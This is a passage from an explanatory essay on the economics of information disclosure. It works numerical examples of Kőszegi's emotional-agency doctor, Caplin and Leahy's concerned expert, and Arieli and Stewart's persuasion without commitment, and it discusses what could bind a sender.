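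Gul and colleagues prefer another explanation, that people give extra weight to the highest and lowest points their chances reach. Waiting lets some people's chances rise to 1/2 before they lose when there is one prize, but makes some people's chances fall to 1/2 before they win when there are two. The experiment doesn't separate this account from diminishing sensitivity. Most students didn't behave as either account predicts. Only about a fifth switched from last to first when the second prize was added, and about 6 percent switched the other way.

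The raffle and box results may differ because of the waiting time. Raffle participants had half an hour to dwell on a discouraging clue, so the feeling of holding a belief could outweigh the feeling of having it change. Students with a box waited only a minute. The prior was also 1/2 in the raffle but 1/3 or 2/3 with the boxes. No experiment has yet varied the waiting time and the prior together, so this explanation is a guess.

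### When the receiver has something to decide

None of these receivers acts on what she learns along the way, so the results are more about enjoyment than persuasion. If a receiver made a decision only after the truth came out, a sender could not influence it by controlling how information is released beforehand.

If the receiver has to make a decision before the outcome is known, even a kind sender should tell her everything at once, rather than give good news in pieces, when the decision matters enough. Suppose the applicant must decide today whether to accept a place elsewhere, and the right decision is worth b to her, on a scale where going from certain rejection to certain admission is worth 1. The friend's hint leads her to the right decision 83 percent of the time, and the whole truth would do so every time. With square roots and no loss aversion, the hint gives her 0.20 + 0.83b and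 the truth gives her b, so he should tell her everything once b is above about 1.2.

A sender with its own aims could also use an enjoyable path to hold the receiver's attention, as the prosecutor used the judge's curiosity. Ely and colleagues suggest that this may happen in politics without anyone planning it. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters have little practical reason to study the candidates, but many follow a close race for the drama and become better informed. A party could not make its primaries more exciting by changing the order in which states vote, provided the order doesn't affect each candidate's chance of winning each state, because total expected suspense and surprise would then be the same in every order.

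## When the sender's promises do not bind

A sender who has promised to follow a disclosure rule may want to break it after learning the facts. The applicant's friend wanted to give her false hope after a rejection, and Chen's doctor would rather frighten a patient than give him the comfort she promised in return for taking the test. Without commitment, what a sender can achieve depends on whether the receiver can check what the sender says.

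Economists call a statement cheap talk if the sender could make it whether or not it was true. A doctor's opinion that a patient is doing well is an example. With verifiable disclosure, the sender can withhold a fact but can't fake one, as when a doctor decides whether to show a patient his lab report. Statements also count as verifiable if the sender would never lie but is willing to withhold facts.

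### A doctor who wants to reassure

Kőszegi, in *Emotional Agency* (2006), studies cheap talk by a doctor who wants exactly what her patient wants. She learns the state of his health, s, and advises him. He then either carries on as before or changes his way of life. His utility is

w × (the well-being he expects after her advice) + (1 − w) × (the well-being he gets).

His feelings are linear in his belief, so he has no taste for or against information as such.

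As a numerical example, suppose s is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Carrying on is right if s is above 0.5, and changing is right if it is below. The right choice gives the patient well-being of s, and the wrong one lowers it by twice the distance between s and 0.5. A doctor who could commit would always recommend the right choice. The patient's average well-being would then be 0.5, and so would his average expectation of it, because a Bayesian's expectations are correct on average.

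Without commitment, she breaks this rule. Suppose w is 0.5, the patient trusts her completely, and s is 0.45. Advising him to carry on lowers his well-being by 0.1, but it makes him expect 0.75 instead of 0.25, so she gives that advice.

More detailed messages don't help, because he would still learn only her recommendation. If "carry on, you're in excellent health" and "carry on, you're fairly healthy" led to the same choice, she would always send the more cheerful one. Moreno de Barreda (2024), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, recalls Crawford and Sobel's similar result that experts whose aims differ from the listener's can convey only coarse information. A slightly biased expert would gain from committing to tell the truth.

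In equilibrium, the doctor recommends a change only if s is below some cutoff c, and the patient allows for this. At the cutoff, the better feeling from "carry on" must exactly offset the harm to his health:

w × [(1 + c)/2 − (0.5 − c)²/(1 − c) − c/2] = (1 − w) × 2(0.5 − c).

The term in brackets is the well-being he expects after "carry on" minus what he expects after "change". With w = 0.5, the solution is c = 0.283. His expected well-being is then 0.576 after "carry on" and 0.141 after "change". About 22 percent of patients carry on when they should change.

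| Weight on feelings, w | Doctor recommends a change if s is below | Patient's average utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.493 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.453 |
| 0.7 | 0.11 | 0.351 |
| 0.8 or more | Never gives useful advice | 0.250 |

For every w, there is also an equilibrium in which the patient ignores the doctor and gets 0.25. When w is below 0.8, the table lists the only equilibrium with useful advice.

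The doctor's kindness therefore makes the patient worse off. If she cared only about his health, she would give accurate advice, and he would also feel better on average. In Kőszegi's model, advice is still not worthless, since a patient who is free to ignore it never does worse than he would without it. Doubling the harm from wrong choices raises utility at w = 0.5 from 0.453 to 0.474, because the doctor then distorts her advice less.

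The loss depends on the patient recognizing her incentive to mislead him. If he believed her advice was always accurate, she would tell him to carry on whenever s was above 0.25. His average well-being would be 0.438, but he would expect 0.625, so his utility would be 0.531, more than under commitment. Anyone who thinks unfounded hope shouldn't count will prefer the sophisticated patient's outcome.

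The outcome can be worse when the doctor makes the decision herself and the patient draws conclusions from it. Suppose changing is right for everyone with s below 0.9, and w is again 0.5. The doctor lets patients carry on if s is above 0.71, which gives an average of 0.464, lower than the 0.490 that would result if she ignored what she knew and made everyone change. Kőszegi's example is an army that defends a hopeless city because a retreat would reveal its weakness. The soldiers guess the reason, so morale suffers anyway, and the army would have done better to commit to surrendering the city.

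### Why silence is bad news

Suppose now that the doctor can show the patient his result, and the patient has no decision to make. If he knows she has the result, she ends up revealing everything. She would show him a nearly perfect result, so if she shows him nothing, he infers that the result is worse. She then wants to show the best of the remaining results too, and the same reasoning applies to each next-best result until only the worst is left.

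The doctor's silence protects the patient only if she might not know the result. In the numerical version, suppose she has the result nine times in ten. Kőszegi's condition for the cutoff v is that a patient who hears nothing expects v, which here becomes 9v² + 2v − 1 = 0, so v = 0.24. She hides the worst 24 percent of results by claiming to have none. The patient's average expectation is still 0.5, because hearing nothing lowers the expectations of patients whose doctors really have no result.

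If he also has a decision to make, she may reveal very bad news and hide moderately bad news. Suppose he should change only if s is below 0.25, a wrong choice does harm equal to four times the distance between s and 0.25, she has the result half the time, and w is 0.5. She reveals any result below 0.21 or above 0.36 and hides those in between. A patient with s = 0.1 would do himself real harm by carrying on, so she tells him.

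This reasoning requires the patient to know which way the doctor is biased. The doctor in Kőszegi's model hides bad news, but the doctor in Chen's might hide good news to make treatment more likely. Mezzetti (2020) shows that if the direction of an expert's bias is uncertain, some experts can use verifiable facts to get exactly the decision they want.

### The concerned expert

Kőszegi's patient is neutral about information, so full disclosure does him no harm. In *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, Caplin and Leahy ask what happens when some patients would rather not know. Barigozzi and Levaggi (2005), in *New Developments in Physician Agency*, set out the model. A patient is waiting for an operation that is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk. He can show the doctor whether he likes early information, and she can then tell him which operation he needs. If p is his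 belief that the risk is low, his feelings while he waits are

ap − b(p − ½)² if he would rather wait to find out,

ap + b(p − ½)² if he would rather know now.

Here a measures how much he likes good news, and b how strongly he feels about certainty. He has no choice to make.

Let a = b = 2. A patient who would rather wait gets 1 if he stays uncertain, 1.5 if he learns that the risk is low and −0.5 if he learns that it is high. Finding out gives him 0.5 on average, so he would like the doctor to promise silence. But a kind doctor who sees that the risk is low will tell him so, because 1.5 is more than 1. Silence then reveals that the risk is high. In equilibrium both kinds of patient learn everything.

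The patient's request for silence fails even though the doctor believes it and wants to help him. The request reflects what he would have chosen before she knew the facts, but once she knows the news is good, telling him makes him happier than staying silent.

The formulas also allow an exception, which Barigozzi and Levaggi don't discuss. If b is more than 2a, the patient prefers uncertainty even to good news. With a = 1 and b = 4, he gets 0.5 from uncertainty, 0 from good news and −1 from bad news, so the doctor has no reason to speak. Patients who want to know gain by asking, so a patient who doesn't ask reveals that he would rather wait. This arrangement can still fail if he comes to read silence as bad news, because she would then have to announce good news to spare him, which would confirm his reading.

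For everyone else, Caplin and Leahy propose a neutral party. Barigozzi and Levaggi quote them as concluding that information must be "kept out of the hands of empathic caregivers".

### How a standard sender can manage without commitment

A self-interested sender facing a standard receiver may not need a neutral party. Arieli and Stewart's *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2026, first posted in 2025) studies a sender who privately runs tests and shows only the results it likes, as a drug company might with its trials. The receiver doesn't know how many tests the sender could run, but the sender can't fake the results it shows.

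In the courtroom, suppose the prosecutor is equally likely to be able to run one test or two. The guilty always test positive, and each test is also positive for 32 percent of the innocent. If the judge knew that only one test had been run, a positive result would raise her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 0.57. Because the prosecutor sometimes runs two, 43 percent of innocent defendants get at least one positive result, and he shows her a positive result whenever he has one. The judge allows for this, so her belief rises only to 0.5. She convicts 60 percent of defendants, the same share as if the prosecutor could commit. If he shows her nothing, or a result from a different kind of test, she acquits.

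Arieli and Stewart prove that the sender can generally achieve its commitment payoff if it can always run at least one test and the receiver has a punishing action. A punishing action is a sensible response to some belief, and the sender never prefers it to the actions its best signal would produce. Acquittal qualifies because the prosecutor always wants a conviction. Without a punishing action, the method can fail. In their counterexample, silence leads to an action that the sender prefers in one of the two states, so a sender with a spare test uses it to learn the state and then stays silent if it is that one.

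The condition that the sender always has a test can be strict. If the sender's preferences don't depend on the state, the chance that it has no test must be no larger than the probability of its least favorite action in every state. Under the prosecutor's best signal, the judge never acquits the guilty, so even a small chance of having no test violates this condition. If the prosecutor has no test 5 percent of the time, the judge must acquit those defendants, guilty or not, and the prosecutor's best conviction rate falls to 57 percent.

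### When the receiver would rather not know

Arieli and Stewart's receiver has standard preferences, so the arguments that follow are extensions of their paper and not published results.

If the judge has to listen and her feelings don't depend on her verdict, the same result holds, and the prosecutor still wins 60 percent of cases.

If the judge can refuse to listen, what the prosecutor can achieve without a binding promise depends on how much she enjoys uncertainty. With k = 1, the best signal she would accept moved her belief in guilt to 0 or 0.58 and led to convictions in 51.5 percent of cases. The prosecutor can reproduce this signal with repeated tests, as long as the judge acquits when he shows her anything else. Her skepticism is reasonable only if he might have run another test and hidden the result.

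With k = 2, the method fails. She would accept only signals that lead to convictions in at most 20 percent of cases, which means acquitting some of the guilty. But a prosecutor with one perfect test could show her conclusive proof against every guilty defendant and win convictions in 30 percent of cases. Arieli and Stewart's basic definition of equilibrium allows her to disbelieve such proof. Their stricter definition does not, so she foresees the proof and refuses to listen, and he wins no convictions, which is worse for him than being unable to prove guilt at all.

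The same problem affects a kind doctor. Schweizer and Szech's vague genetic test gives some healthy patients a bad result. If the doctor could also run an exact test privately, she would show those patients proof that they are healthy. The remaining patients would then infer that they were ill. In the worked case, the patient's expected utility would fall from 0.285 to 0.250, its value under full disclosure. Bad news can't serve as a punishment here because the doctor has proof of good news, which the patient has to believe.

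When a receiver values information only for making better decisions, their suspicion that the sender is hiding evidence can replace the sender's commitment. But a receiver who wants to remain partly uncertain needs a sender who cannot resolve that uncertainty.

### What can bind a sender

| Policy | What the sender wants to do later | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice to Kőszegi's patient | Recommend whatever suits healthy people | A fixed medical threshold, or access to the result |
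| Vague genetic test | Reassure healthy patients who got the bad result | A laboratory that never produces an exact result |
| Silence for a patient who would rather wait | Announce good news | A rule against reporting either result unless he asks |
| Chen's comfort after a test | Frighten the patient into treatment | An automatic report that the doctor can't change |

A laboratory protocol is the strongest of these commitments. Schweizer and Szech contrast their doctor, who learns no more than the patient, with Kőszegi's, who learns more. When the laboratory pools blood samples, their doctor has no exact result to leak. Chen points out that a device could also select the message about a patient's prognosis without the doctor seeing the prognosis. That would be harder to arrange, because a prognosis often rests on a doctor's judgment. Even if a machine delivered the comforting message, the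 doctor could still add a warning.

A right of access to records helps Kőszegi's patient most. If he can check his own blood sugar, the doctor gains nothing by slanting her advice, and his utility at w = 0.5 rises from 0.453 to 0.5. This assumes he can interpret what he reads. USC Schaeffer's *When patient access to results complicates care*, an opinion piece, defends a doctor who shielded a patient from a false diagnosis that would have caused her severe stress. Access doesn't help the patient who would rather wait. He can choose not to look, but his doctor can still volunteer good news, and he will notice if she doesn't.

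Rules set before the facts are known can cover both patients, but existing ones mostly favor disclosure. According to Relias Media's *AMA rejects therapeutic privilege, advises giving patients full story*, the American Medical Association's ethics council called it "ethically unacceptable" to withhold medical information without the patient's consent, even if the patient might not withstand bad news. The AMA's *Withholding information from patients* (2022) tells doctors to fit disclosure to the patient's preferences and to follow a definite plan so that a delay doesn't become permanent. A patient could therefore agree in advance not to be told. But the agreement would have to forbid good news as well as bad to protect him, and a doctor who can choose when to speak can still reveal the answer by speaking early when the news is good.

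Kőszegi notes that detailed rules work poorly where expertise matters most, because nobody can describe in advance every case that calls for judgment. A cruder rule, such as always giving the same warning, is easier to enforce. Kőszegi interprets the US Department of Homeland Security's nearly constant terrorism alerts as a rule of this kind. On this reading, officials would have issued informative warnings too rarely, for fear of causing panic, so they made a point of warning all the time. As a result, the public learns almost nothing from an alert.

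Reputation may help when rules can't bind the sender. Arieli and Stewart cite work showing that a sender who talks to many receivers can sometimes get close to its commitment payoff through cheap talk alone. Doctors see many patients, but confidentiality makes it hard for one patient to find out whether an earlier patient's reassurance was justified.
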